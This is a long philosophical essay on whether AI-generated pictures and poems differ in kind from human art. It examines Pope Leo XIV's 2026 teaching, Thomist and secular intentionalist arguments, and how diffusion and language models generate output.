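# Whether AI-generated images and text differ in kind from human art, and what the difference means for creative institutions

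## What an ontological difference would be, and how machines generate pictures and text

On 2 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a gathering at the Vatican that an "ontological difference" separates art from what a machine can generate, "even before an aesthetic one" (*To the Artists participating in the Meeting*, 2026). His reason was that the machine works by statistical calculation on millions of images that other people made.

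Generative models are programs that train on a great many existing works, called the training data, and then produce new images or text from the statistical patterns they have learned. A person usually starts one with a prompt, an instruction in everyday words. The result is called the model's output, a term that leaves open whether it is art. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone, and other models write poems and stories on request. Churches, courts, prize juries, publishers and museums have to decide what to do with such work. Their rules tend to assume an answer to a much older question, which is whether a work's origin is part of what the work is.

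The claim that AI output differs in kind from human art also has secular defenders. According to *Advances in Art* (2026), the output can match human work on the surface even though it comes from something with no body, self, experience or intention of the kind that art has historically required.

### Two kinds of difference

Ontology is the branch of philosophy that asks what sorts of things there are and what makes each one the sort of thing it is. An ontological difference is a difference in what things are, and it can exist between two things that look or read exactly alike. An aesthetic difference is a difference in how things look, sound or read, or in the experience they give. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a genuine note ontologically but not aesthetically. It has the same paper, ink and engraving, but it is not money because the central bank did not issue it.

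So an object's history alone can sometimes make it a different kind of thing, but every object's history also includes many facts that don't. For example, nobody thinks paintings finished on a Tuesday are a separate kind of thing. Anyone who holds that human and machine pictures differ ontologically needs to explain why being made by a human or a machine is part of what a picture is, when the day it was finished is not.

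The philosopher Gregory Currie raised a related worry about Jerrold Levinson's view of musical works, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ontology of Art* (2011) recounts. Levinson holds that a musical work is a structure of sounds as indicated by a composer at a particular time, so composing creates something new even if the structure itself already existed. Currie asked whether Alexander Fleming, in discovering penicillin, also created another entity, penicillin-as-discovered-by-Fleming. If he did not, it is hard to see why composers could create new entities by composing. The law settles which facts about a banknote's origin count, but art has no comparable authority, which is a large part of why the dispute lasts.

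The term "aesthetic" is also ambiguous, since it covers both how a thing looks and what it is like to experience it. In 1899 the Danish physician Carl Lange imagined a copy of a painting that nothing could distinguish from the original. He thought the two would give the same enjoyment until people learned which was which, and that the copy's value would then fall to almost nothing. Arthur Danto took up the same puzzle in *Aesthetic Responses and Works of Art* (1981). He reasoned that if our response to an object were bare perception, two outwardly identical objects should draw much the same response, so any difference between the responses must come from the concepts we bring. On this account, knowing an object's origin can change the experience of it without changing how it looks. The pope's "before" is therefore best read as a claim about order, meaning that the ontological difference does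 not depend on an aesthetic one, though it may well produce one.

### Three pictures

A painter whose brother has died paints the bare cherry tree outside his house in winter. Call this picture A. Someone else types "a cherry tree in winter" into an image model and keeps the first result, picture B, which happens to look exactly like A. The likeness is a coincidence, not a case of memorisation, in which a model has stored a training work closely enough to reproduce it. A third person, an artist, spends weeks with the same model. She trains it further on pictures she chooses, rejects several hundred results, reworks the ones she keeps, and ends with picture C.

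A and B might differ in their maker, in how they were made, or in the object itself. A grieving person made A, while a program and someone who typed five words made B. Making A took days of looking and deciding, and making B took a few seconds of arithmetic. It matters little that A is a canvas and B is a file, since a scanner can turn A into a file and a printer can put B on canvas. A more serious suggestion is that A shows a particular tree, the brother's, while B shows no particular tree.

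A difference in one of these places does not imply a difference in another. On some theories, different makers can produce the same work. Currie holds that a work is a type of action, the discovery of a certain structure by a certain route, and that neither the person nor the date is essential to it. He imagines a twin of Picasso on a distant duplicate of Earth who arrives in the same way at a canvas indistinguishable from *Guernica*, and concludes that the two canvases are instances of one work. On the same theory, A and B are different works, however alike they look, because the routes to them had almost nothing in common.

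The philosopher David Davies identifies the work with the single performance that produced it, so even Picasso's twin would have made a second work. On a theory like his, any difference in the act is a difference in the work. Many philosophers reject such theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the writer Mary McCarthy's retort to an early version of the idea: "You cannot hang an event on a wall, only a picture." *Art, Ontology of* similarly argues that paintings are concrete objects, which we value partly for what the painter achieved, and that even abstract works seem to be the products of an activity rather than the activity itself. If so, someone who shows that B came about by calculation has so far shown something about the act, and still needs to argue that the picture differs as a result. The pope's sentence needs the same argument, since its reason concerns calculation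 and its conclusion concerns art.

Two people can also seem to disagree when they are comparing different things. *Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination* (2025), a study of generated pictures of biblical stories, argues that the essential difference is the lack of an author's intention, and that any symbolic depth comes from the viewer. It also reports the contrary view of Kostas Terzidis, Fabrocini and Lee that the artist's intention is irrelevant if we consider only the outcome. The first view compares makers and the second compares objects, so a person could consistently accept both. The remaining dispute is over which comparison determines what the picture is.

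Picture C makes the line harder to draw. It came from the same program as B, so a rule based on tools groups it with B. But a person made choices throughout, so a rule based on choices groups it with A.

### The same case in words

Suppose a widower writes four lines about winter. Someone else asks a language model for a short poem about winter and loss and gets the same four lines. A third writer works with the model for months. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a case close to the third, in which people steered a machine poet through critique, selection and sequencing, and suggests that originality in such work shifts toward curation.

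Two texts are exactly alike if they have the same words in the same order. The ontological claim is harder to defend for text than for images. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that people can forge a painting but not a poem, since any accurate copy of the words is an instance of the poem. On that view, a copy's history doesn't affect which poem it is, so the widower's four lines and the model's identical lines seem to be two instances of the same poem.

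In Jorge Luis Borges's 1939 story, by contrast, the French writer Pierre Menard sets out to compose a text identical to *Don Quixote* without copying it, and the narrator finds his version a different work from Cervantes's. In 1971 Anthony Savile used the story against Goodman, arguing that two authors in very different settings could produce the same words and still have written two works. Goodman and Catherine Elgin answered that Menard would have produced only a replica of Cervantes's book. Some years before Savile, Ruby Meager had held that two people who independently write the same sequence of words have written the same work, whatever their motives. But her account would not automatically count the machine's poem as a work, because for her a work is the product of a person's activity. A reader who agrees with Goodman about poems and with Lange about paintings could conclude that origin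 matters for pictures but not for verse.

### How an image model makes a picture

Nearly all current image generators work by removing noise, which looks like the random speckle on an untuned television. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite processes. The first gradually adds noise to real pictures until only noise is left. The model learns to reverse this, turning noise into a picture that could have come from the same collection. Two versions of the method, diffusion and flow matching, dominate current image models, according to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), and flow matching has the simpler mathematics.

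In training, the program takes a captioned picture x₀ and some random noise ε, and mixes them in a proportion σ between 0 and 1:

x_σ = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε

The network receives the mixture, the value of σ and the caption, and is trained to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. If a point has a brightness of 0.8 in the picture and −0.4 in the noise, its brightness in an equal mixture is 0.2, and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. The program compares the network's prediction with the correct value, adjusts the network slightly, and repeats this for an enormous number of pictures and noise levels.

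To generate a picture, the program starts at σ = 1 with fresh noise and no picture underneath. The network still predicts a direction, the program takes a small step against it, toward σ = 0, and the network predicts again. (In the one-point example, a single full step would give −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8, the original brightness.) At the start, almost any picture is compatible with the noise, so the prediction is a vague average over many possibilities. Each step narrows the possibilities, so broad structure appears first and detail later, a pattern Lai and colleagues call coarse-to-fine. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a system from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports 40 steps for the full version and 4 for a fast version with comparable results.

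Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, divide an image model into three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into lists of numbers, the noise-removing network, which takes those numbers as an additional input at every step, and a decoder that turns the result into pixels. The decoder is needed because the network works on a compressed version of the image. In Qwen-Image-2.0, a picture 2,048 pixels square is compressed to a grid of 128 by 128 points with 64 numbers at each.

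Many systems also amplify the effect of the prompt. *Haste Makes Waste* (2026) describes how the model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large runs its network both with the prompt and without it, and combines the two predictions using a number ω, the guidance scale:

v = v_without + ω·(v_with − v_without)

At ω = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect. Higher values exaggerate whatever difference the words make.

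Commercial systems commonly pass a prompt through a language model that rewrites it before it reaches the image model. Abdulrahman and colleagues give the example of "a cherry tree in winter", for which the image model drew spring blossom when given only those words. The rewritten prompt added bare branches, light snow, a quiet landscape and perhaps an overcast sky, and excluded blossom. If picture B came from a system of this kind, its maker asked for a tree and a season, and a second program added the snow and the grey sky. The starting noise determined much of the rest, since another random draw would have produced a different tree. The artist of picture C can change the words, the noise, the guidance scale or the network itself.

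"Statistical calculation" on other people's images fairly describes most of this process, but it leaves out some human judgement. The developers of Qwen-Image-2.0 chose the last batch of training pictures partly by hand for their aesthetic quality. They then trained the model further on scores from reward models, which are programs they had fitted to records of which images people preferred.

### How a language model writes

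A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and a program adjusts the model whenever it gave the real next token too low a probability. This is repeated over a vast quantity of text. To write, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the cherry tree stood" it might give "bare" 30 per cent, "alone" 15 per cent and "algebra" almost zero. The program randomly picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The same prompt can produce many different poems because each pick is random, as the starting noise is when a program generates an image.

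Prediction is usually only the first stage of training. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes both stages for the language model that rewrites the image generator's prompts. This model first learned, by next-token prediction, to expand short, casual requests into detailed picture descriptions. Another model had produced the requests by shortening the descriptions. The developers then had the rewriting model write many candidate prompts, fed them to the image generator, and reinforced the ones whose pictures scored well for beauty and accuracy.

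An image model revises the whole picture at every step, whereas a language model's basic writing loop adds a token and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The language model may still have a plan for the end of a line when it begins one, because the loop describes how tokens are produced and reveals little about what the network computes before producing each one. The contrast is also not absolute, since *LaDiR* (2025) applies the noise-removing method to reasoning in language models.

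### Difference in kind and difference in worth

Whether A and B are different kinds of thing is a descriptive question, separate from the evaluative question of whether one is better. The two are easy to confuse because people use the word "art" both to classify and to praise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* credits the philosopher George Dickie with separating these uses in 1969. An archaeologist who lists tools, clothes and artworks from a dig is classifying, while someone who calls a plate of couscous a work of art is paying a compliment. Critics call plays bad and novels insipid without denying that they are art, so picture A could be clumsy and still be art, and picture B could be lovely without being art.

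Whether a picture is art is also a separate question from what sort of thing it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a novel and a sculpture may be different sorts of entity, and that nobody has to settle this before calling both artworks. Philosophers mostly agree that an artwork must be an artifact, an object that someone intentionally created for a purpose, but this condition does not settle whether B is art. It excludes trees and peacock feathers but not necessarily machine output, even for people who deny that a model can create anything.

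Some arguments that seem to establish a difference in kind are really about worth. Lange, for example, thought a perfect copy has little value because we admire artists for overcoming difficulties that few others could, and nobody overcame any to make the copy. The same reasoning lowers the value of picture B. It raises the value of picture C if the artist's weeks of work were hard, and lowers the value of a painting that its painter made easily. Difficulty comes in degrees and occurs in both handmade and machine-made pictures, so an argument from difficulty can rank the three pictures but cannot sort them into two kinds.

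## The Catholic case that machine output is a different kind of thing

Only one paragraph of Leo XIV's short October address concerns artificial intelligence. Besides the ontological difference and the statistical calculation, Leo says there that algorithms lack "the spark of the human", which he did not explain to his audience. He was quoting *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter in which a pope sets out official teaching), signed on 15 May 2026. The encyclical contains most of the argument, and an encyclical carries more authority in the Church than a speech to visitors.

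### What the pope argues

In paragraph 99 Leo writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce", because they lack the feelings, relationships and spiritual outlook through which people grow wise. *Pope Leo builds Church's case that an A.I. output is not art* (Schrader, 2026) quotes a fuller list from the same part of the encyclical: the systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what love or friendship means. Leo grants that machine learning can be very effective, but he calls it "a form of statistical adaptation" without "inner growth", unlike human learning, in which choices, mistakes and forgiveness change a person over the years.

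Several of his other arguments are about people, and would stand even if machine pictures were the same kind of thing as paintings. In paragraph 100 he worries that getting texts and images so easily can "weaken personal creativity and judgment", and in paragraph 113 that intelligence overshadows the rest of life once people treat it as supreme. Leo XIV had already warned of passive consumers of "unthought thoughts" and of anonymous products "without ownership or love" in his message of 24 January 2026, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*. Someone could agree with most of this and still think that picture B, the cherry tree from a one-line prompt, is the same kind of thing as a painting. "Unthought thoughts" comes closest to the October claim, because it describes the products themselves.

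In the October address, Leo XIV also argued that search engines return what already exists and tend to give people what they already want, while art keeps raising questions. In a 2025 speech on cinema, excerpted in swissmiss' *Pope Leo XIV and the Algorithm* (2025), he had similarly said that algorithms tend to repeat what "works", but art "opens up what is possible". If that is true, the difference is an aesthetic one that anyone could discover by looking at enough pictures, and it would shrink if models became less predictable.

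In paragraphs 118 to 122 of the encyclical, Leo argues against transhumanism, the hope that technology will free people from human limits. Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit who is undersecretary of the Vatican's department for culture and education, explained in an interview that people often flourish through their limits and not in spite of them (Spadaro and Jacobson, *To Dwell in Possibility*, 2026). In paragraph 122, Leo writes that living with limits teaches people to sense fraternity and injustice. This is the spark that he holds authentic art preserves.

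Eight days after the October address, Leo XIV (2026) came close to defining art when he spoke to a group of museum directors, in *Partecipanti al Meeting dei Direttori dei Musei di tutto il mondo*. In the English wording of Catholic Culture's *Art is an imitation of God’s work, Pope tells museum directors*, art is a creative process by which human beings imitate God when they "shape matter and imbue it with a transcendent meaning". He did not mention AI that day, but he described art as something human beings do, so nothing a machine does by itself could be art in his sense of the word. His definition leaves open whether there is a real difference between two pictures that look the same, one made by a person and one by a machine.

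### The older sources

Spadaro traces the encyclical's foundations to the Holy See's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. The departments concede that AI can produce text and images "indistinguishable from human compositions", so their case cannot depend on how things look. They object to calling a machine intelligent just because it gives the right responses, "regardless of how those responses are generated". They hold that intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body. One of their examples is the artisan who can see a form in inert matter that others miss and has the skill to bring it out. They conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not count as an artificial form of it.

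The idea of the spark goes back at least to *Letter of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to Artists* (1999), which distinguishes a creator from a craftsman. A creator brings something out of nothing, which only God can do. A craftsman gives form and meaning to something that already exists. Human artists are craftsmen in this sense, and God passes them "a spark of his own surpassing wisdom". This distinction counts against reading the October address as saying that machine output is different simply because models depend on existing images. Human artists also work on what already exists, so the difference has to rest on the model's lack of that spark.

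Much of this case comes from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose thought the Church has long favoured. In the *Summa Theologiae* he defines art as right reason about things to be made. This includes shipbuilding as much as painting, and he considers art a settled ability in the maker's intellect. He separates it from prudence, which is right reason about how to act. John Paul II draws much the same distinction when he writes that we cannot yet judge an artist's moral character from the capacity to produce objects.

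The French philosopher Jacques Maritain built a modern theory of art on this account. In *Art and Scholasticism* (1920) he located art in the mind and treated manual dexterity as an outward condition of it. In *Creative Intuition in Art and Poetry* (1953) he added that a poem or painting reveals both something in the world and the self of its maker.

On this account a machine has no art, because art is an ability of the intellect and a machine has no intellect. It can still produce orderly things. Aquinas observed that a clock moves in an orderly way without any reason of its own, because a person's reason arranged its parts, and he would presumably have said the same of an image model.

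### The argument in steps

Leo never sets the argument out in order. Put together, the texts give something like this:

1. A generative model produces pictures and texts by statistical calculation on works that other people made. (Needs no faith.)
2. The model has no body and no experiences, and does not understand what it produces. (Needs no faith.)
3. The spark is an ability to sense fraternity and injustice, and only a being that lives with human limits acquires it. (Needs no faith as a claim about how people learn, but does as a claim about where the ability comes from.)
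4. So the model lacks the spark. (Follows from 2 and 3.)
5. Authentic art comes from makers who have the spark and use it to give matter a meaning. (Needs faith if the meaning is transcendent and the making imitates God's.)
6. So the model does not make things in the way that an artist makes art. (Follows from 4 and 5.)
7. So what the model makes is a different kind of thing from art, even where the two look alike.

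Premise 3 adds the word "only" to Leo's claim because step 4 does not follow without it. Leo writes that people learn through their limits, which leaves open whether some other being could learn the same thing another way. A secular opponent is most likely to attack premise 2, at least for future machines. Apart from that, an atheist could accept a weaker version of every premise, which may be why Leo could offer the argument to artists and curators without asking what they believed.

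### From the maker to the thing made

Steps 1 to 6 are about the maker, but step 7 is about the thing made, and the earlier steps don't justify that move. A sewing machine has no body or childhood either, and a seam it stitches is still a seam. To reach step 7, the argument needs the further premise that how a work came about is part of what the work is. Philosophers such as Currie and Davies defend similar premises on secular grounds, and the Catholic texts come close to stating this one in several places.

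*Antiqua et Nova* comes close to arguing that machine output is a different kind of thing when it objects to judging responses without regard to how a machine generated them. But that objection concerns intelligence, which belongs to an agent, so how the agent reaches its answers bears on whether it is intelligent. A picture is a product, so the objection does not automatically apply to it. Someone can agree that a pocket calculator does not think and still hold that its 12 is the same number as a mathematician's 12.

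Leo told the museum directors that art is a process. That definition would close the gap by making art differ in kind from a machine's output, but art would then also differ in kind from picture A, which is a canvas. Leo would only have been comparing an activity with an object, and he clearly meant more than that. Later in the same speech he said that matter is memory and that the works in museums are testimonies of a history. Testimony is a good model for the difference he needs, because a sentence can be testimony when a witness says it and not when a parrot does, even if recordings of the two sound the same. But he was talking about museum collections, and he did not argue that every artwork is testimony.

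John Paul II is more explicit, writing that artists express themselves so fully in making a work that it becomes "a unique disclosure of their own being", and that works of art "speak of their authors". He may mean that viewers can learn about an artist from the work. That is often true, but it does not separate A from B, because a viewer who saw only B could mistakenly read the same grief into it. Or he may mean that a work is a disclosure in the way that a confession is one. In that case A and B do differ in kind, because a page only looks like a confession if nobody confessed. John Paul II was not writing about machines and had no reason to choose between these meanings. Leo does need to choose, but the October address contains no sign that he has.

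The best support is probably in Aquinas. In the *Summa*'s discussion of truth, he argues that a thing relates essentially to the mind on which it depends for its being, and only accidentally to minds that come to know it. A house relates essentially to the architect's mind, and people call it a true house when it matches the form the architect had in mind. Similarly, words are true as signs of a true thought. He extends the idea to nature, where every creature relates essentially to the mind of God. Only this claim about nature requires faith, and it gives a believer an extra reason to accept the missing premise, since it would be odd if everything else in the world took its identity from the mind behind it but paintings did not.

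Aquinas's views fit this case awkwardly. He thought that the forms craftsmen give to matter are accidental, meaning that carving gives wood a new shape but leaves it wood. Two pictures with the same shapes and colours would then have the same form. He also held that we praise a craftsman, as a craftsman, for the quality of the work and not for the will with which he did it. A Thomist can reconcile these views with the Catholic case by granting that a human picture and an identical machine picture share a form, and adding that they stand in different relations to a mind. That difference is real, but whether it is "ontological" depends on whether a relation to a maker can be part of what a thing is. Leo offers suggestions on this point but no argument.

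### The spark

Even with the missing premise added, the whole argument depends on the spark, and the two popes use the word differently. John Paul II describes it as a share in God's wisdom. He also calls the artistic vocation a "divine spark" and says that not everyone is called to be an artist in the specific sense. In paragraph 122, Leo treats it as something anyone might have, because anyone can learn from human limits. The October address mentions it only as something algorithms lack.

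Leo's version is closer to conscience than to talent. According to Schrader, Leo hears a longing for unity in Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, sees a protest against dehumanisation in Picasso's *Guernica*, and takes the film *Schindler's List* as an appeal not to forget the past. Longing, protesting and appealing are things that people do, which suits the idea that a work is somebody's act. But the examples are narrow, since it is hard to find fraternity or injustice in a still life, a fugue or the patterned tiles common in churches. Picture A arguably qualifies because a man who has lost his brother painted it, but a painting of the same tree by a neighbour who liked the light might not.

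In the Italian text of Leo XIV's address, *Artisti partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dal Dicastero per la Cultura e l'Educazione* (2026), culture and art keep the spark "quando sono autentiche", when they are authentic. The condition is easier to miss in the English, which has "authentic culture and art". It implies that some human art is inauthentic and does not keep the spark. If Leo is right, every machine picture lacks the spark, but so do many handmade ones, so the spark would not separate all human art from machine output.

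Leo's defenders could answer that an inauthentic painting is a failed attempt at something a model cannot attempt. Similarly, an insincere promise is still a promise, but a parrot that squawks "I promise" has not made one. This seems right to the extent that a painting is like a promise. But it again locates the difference in what the maker can do, so it still depends on the missing premise.

### Spadaro on risk

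Spadaro explains the difference by the artist's exposure to risk and loss as well as by the spark. In the July/August 2026 issue of the Catholic magazine Commonweal, he starts from a question that Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher asked in 2021, whether an AI that wrote the best screenplay of the year should win the Oscar. He thinks that the Academy might one day give the prize to a machine, and that the screenplay could be faultless and even moving. A model can write a sonnet in perfect metre without knowing what it is to be in love. But he argues that what it writes "answers to no one, risks nothing, loses nothing", whereas a work of art "carries within it a biography, a desire, a wound".

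Spadaro anticipates the objection that modern artists have often tried to remove themselves from their work, for instance by leaving it to chance. He replies that they always did this deliberately and at some risk, so even the author's disappearance was a kind of signature. A composer who throws dice to pick the notes has still decided to throw them, and has to face the audience afterwards.

Risk comes in degrees, and many painters take very little. Someone who paints cherry trees on Sundays for pleasure risks only an afternoon. Spadaro's remarks on mortality suggest an answer, though he does not put it this way. He writes that a machine does not die, and so does not know what it means to receive time as a gift. A person who paints spends hours from a limited supply, however pleasant they are. On this reading, the condition covers all human work and no machine's. It is also a weak condition,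 because whoever typed the prompt for picture B spent a few seconds of a finite life too.

His sentence depends on the word "within". A scanner could not detect the wound in picture A, because picture B has all the same marks. The wound is within A only if A's history is part of A. Spadaro assumes this, as a magazine essayist may, so his reading makes the Catholic position more vivid but does not supply the argument it lacks.

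### Objections from within theology

Published criticism of the encyclical bears on art only indirectly. A contributor to The Immanent Frame, a site about religion and public life, credits Leo with bringing a moral dimension to the subject but argues that AI is stranger than earlier technologies. Everyone sees the internet as a tool, but AI could take the place of human agency, and the contributor thinks that Leo deals with this only in part. If the contributor is right, the argument about art has a problem too. The Holy See classifies a generative system as "a tool, not a person", which implies that any art belongs to the person using the tool, or that there is none. That classification doesn't easily cover something that does an agent's work without being a person. The Vatican departments have a reply, which is that such systems pursue goals that people gave them, even when nobody can reconstruct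 how they reached them, and that responsibility stays with the people who build and use them.

Spadaro also complained to his interviewer, Jacobson, that the encyclical sometimes treats the technology sector too much as a single block, when some people in Silicon Valley work on AI safety from motives like the pope's. They were not discussing art at that point, but a similar complaint fits the October address, in which Leo spoke of "what a machine can generate" as if it were all one thing.

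A harder objection comes from the doctrine of creation. John Paul II calls God the divine Artist and presents human makers as his image. But in the traditional Christian view, God learned nothing through limits when he made the world and had nothing to lose by making it. If the model for all artists needed neither finitude nor wounds, it is hard to see why art would require them.

A believer might point to the Incarnation, in which, as Spadaro puts it, God descends into human fragility and transforms it from within. That explains why Christians value fragility, but not how God could be an artist at the creation, before he had taken on a human life. A better reply is that living with limits is the human way of having the spark, and that God has the spark itself without limits. This is a natural view for a Catholic, since John Paul II insists on the infinite distance between Creator and creature.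 But if the spark can exist without human limits, a machine's lack of them does not prove that it lacks the spark. The believer then has to add that God gave the spark to human beings and not to machines. That position is consistent, but the argument now needs faith and loses much of its appeal to secular readers.

One can also argue from Catholic premises that engineers are makers in God's image, and that a model's pictures are therefore indirectly human work. Leo partly supports this in paragraph 111, where he compares developers with the creators of artistic and literary works, since both have to consider the values they put into what they make. Spadaro concludes that computer code is a creation. The natural Thomist reply is that the engineers made the model and not the picture, because they had an image generator in mind and not a bare cherry tree.

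### What follows for the three pictures

Picture A is art on every version of the argument. Picture B falls on the other side of Leo's line, and the Thomist account can explain fairly exactly why. Whoever typed the prompt had a cherry tree and a season in mind, and B matches that much, but nobody had its branches, snow or grey sky in mind. B therefore depends on its maker's mind for only a couple of its features and otherwise resembles frost on a window. The weakness of this account is that it makes the difference a matter of degree, whereas Leo claimed a difference in kind. A prompt of two hundred words would put more of B into somebody's mind beforehand, and there is no obvious point at which the words become enough.

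The argument works more easily for the widower's four lines about winter. A lament needs someone who has lost something, so a model's identical lines might, as Goodman thought, be the same poem, but they would be nobody's lament. Poets do write laments for invented losses, but these still come "from within", in Leo's phrase, because a poet who makes up a widower has lost something at some time and is working from that. Leo's point that AI systems do not understand what they produce also applies more clearly to sentences, which people write in order to be understood, than to the snow on a branch.

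The texts give the least guidance on picture C. In October Leo did not discuss artists who use AI. He spoke of telling "human art" from "what is produced by machines", as though every picture had to be one or the other, and C is both. His other writings mostly count in C's favour. In the January message he looked forward to people growing through "the wise use of the powerful tools at our service", and he warned against surrendering one's imagination to machines. The artist of picture C did not surrender hers. She rejected several hundred results because they were not what she wanted, which she could only do with some form already in mind.

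Spadaro's views support the same conclusion. He holds that removing the resistance of the medium abolishes creativity, and she met plenty of resistance. In Commonweal he also writes warmly of the Italian artist Michelangelo Pistoletto, who speaks of "algorithmic spirituality", and he suggests that AI can be a mirror that gives people back their own capacity to make worlds. Maritain would not count it against her that her hand never touched the picture.

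One objection is that Leo asks in paragraph 140 for restraint in using AI, which the French and Italian versions call fasting. A more serious one is that C was still produced by calculation on millions of other people's images, and that calculation was part of how he set machine output apart in October. C belongs with B if the calculation is what matters, and with A if the spark is. Leo mentioned both in consecutive sentences, and pictures A and B are classified the same way whichever he was relying on.

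## The case that art and writing need someone who means them

The Catholic argument lacks a premise connecting the maker to the thing made. Several secular writers have offered one that does not involve a spark. They argue that a poem or picture is the kind of thing it is because somebody meant something by it. This is at least more definite than the usual complaint. Perlow reports in *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* that his poetry friends now concede that language models can write poems on demand but insist that the results lack style, emotion, creativity, "or something".

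Intentionalism is the view that what a text or picture means depends on what its maker meant. Its boldest defenders add that if nobody meant anything, there is no text, and they applied this to computers decades before language models could write passable poetry.

### The poem on the beach

In 1982 two American literary critics, Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels, published "Against Theory" in the journal Critical Inquiry. They imagine someone walking along a beach who finds marks in the sand that spell out the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal". The walker reads it in the ordinary way. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first.

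As Siraganian (2021) explains in *Against Theory, now with bots!*, the walker can now account for the marks in only two ways. Either an agent meant them, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or they are an effect of erosion and similar processes. If erosion made them, Knapp and Michaels conclude that the marks are not words at all, just "accidental likenesses of language", rather than words with an uncertain meaning or only a dictionary meaning. The critic Stanley Fish later made the same point with a rock that seems to have "help" carved into it. He argued that once you decide erosion cut the letters, you lose all interest in interpreting them.

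Suppose the waves left only the four letters GIFT in the sand. An English reader sees a present and a German reader sees poison, and nothing in the sand makes either of them right. People usually settle this by asking which language the writer was using. Michaels argues in *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition* (December 2025) that readers always rely on an answer to that question, even when they think they are looking only at the words. Anyone who sees the marks on the beach as a poem already sees them as the work of someone who knew English and had the idea of a line of verse.

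Wordsworth's poem also shows what readers would lose. It ends with a dead girl rolling round with the rocks, stones and trees. Cleanth Brooks heard horror at her lifelessness in those lines, while F. W. Bateson heard comfort, since she had become part of a living nature. They disagreed about what Wordsworth was doing, and one of them could be wrong. If the sea had produced the lines by accident, each man could have reported only how they affected him. Michaels describes this as the difference between saying a text makes me think of my grandma and saying it is about my grandma.

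Michaels follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in treating an intention as part of the description of an act, the answer to "why are you saying that?" He rejects the picture that leads many people to resist intentionalism, in which an intention is a private thought that precedes and causes the writing and that no reader could inspect. Authors can therefore be mistaken about their own intentions. Someone who thought he was only joking can come to see that he was also trying to hurt someone.

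Knapp and Michaels extend the beach story. A small submarine surfaces, and people in lab coats climb out and cheer because their experiment has worked. The walker changes his mind again, since there is now evidence of an author. The engineers of a language model had no particular poem in mind, so they differ from the people in the submarine, who set out to put that poem on that beach.

### Language models and the beach

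In "Against Theory" (1982), Knapp and Michaels also asked whether computers can speak. They argued that language cannot exist without intention, so "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions", which they treated as a matter for evidence. By this argument, if today's models have no intentions, they produce no language.

*Again Theory* (2023), a Critical Inquiry online forum on language models, started from Knapp and Michaels's essay *Against Theory*. *Presence in Language Learning Models* (Katz, 2023) summarises their position by then, which was that ChatGPT's output is not really text and that people who think it means something are under a delusion, perhaps a pleasant and harmless one. The question had already reached classrooms. In The Common Reader's *Who Speaks Here?*, a teacher wondered whether ChatGPT had analysed a poem badly or had output text that looked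 like a bad analysis.

A language model does not fit either half of the beach walker's choice very well. If the sea picked each of the first stanza's 115 letters and spaces at random from the 27 available, the odds against getting Wordsworth's words would be more than 10¹⁶⁴ to 1. A language model needs no such luck to produce English verse, because it learned from a vast number of sentences that people meant. Siraganian quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called the AI of 2019 "parasitic on human intelligence", and that seems a better description than "accidental". But this dependence on human words doesn't refute Knapp and Michaels. An echo also depends on somebody's words, and it at least repeats what one person shouted. A model recombines the words of millions of people, so unless it has memorised a passage, it isn't repeating any one person's message.

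Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, similarly argue that there is no fact about what a model's sentences say, because the model lacks the intentions needed to settle their meaning. Their argument starts from ambiguity. Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see the cricket bat and naturally assumes she means that, but most people would still judge that what she said was false. So her intention settled the meaning, even though her hearers had a more sensible interpretation. They then extend the point to all words, since conventions give a word its meaning only within a language, and somebody has to be speaking that language. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in London and footwear in Toronto.

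Suppose one of the widower's four lines about winter contains the word "she", meaning his wife. When a model produces the identical line after someone asks for a short poem about winter and loss, there is no answer to who "she" is. Poets often invent the people they write about, but then the poet has decided that she is invented. This is the clearest case so far of two texts that differ in kind even though their words are the same.

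Against this view, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that meaning is "a low bar". They think an ordinary theory of human language already covers chatbots, without crediting them with intentions or rationality, because people's words can also differ from what they have in mind. In 1970 the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, a longtime opponent of intentionalism, gave the example of a newspaper misprint that described a man as arguing "like a man filled with righteous indigestion". Nobody meant that, but readers understand it, or they would not find it funny.

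Knapp and Michaels could reply that the misprint occurred inside a sentence somebody did mean. This reply covers the misprint but not a whole poem by a model. Neither I nor the compiler of a phrasebook means anything by the sentences in it, yet "Where is the station?" is plainly an English question.

 

Hattangadi and Schoubye therefore seem to go too far. The model's four lines have their ordinary English meaning, with some gaps, such as who "she" is, but nobody is saying them. They differ from the widower's lines roughly as the phrasebook's question differs from a traveller's. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, reaches a compatible view from literary theory, that the meaning models calculate can look like ours on the surface but sits "fundamentally differently in our world".

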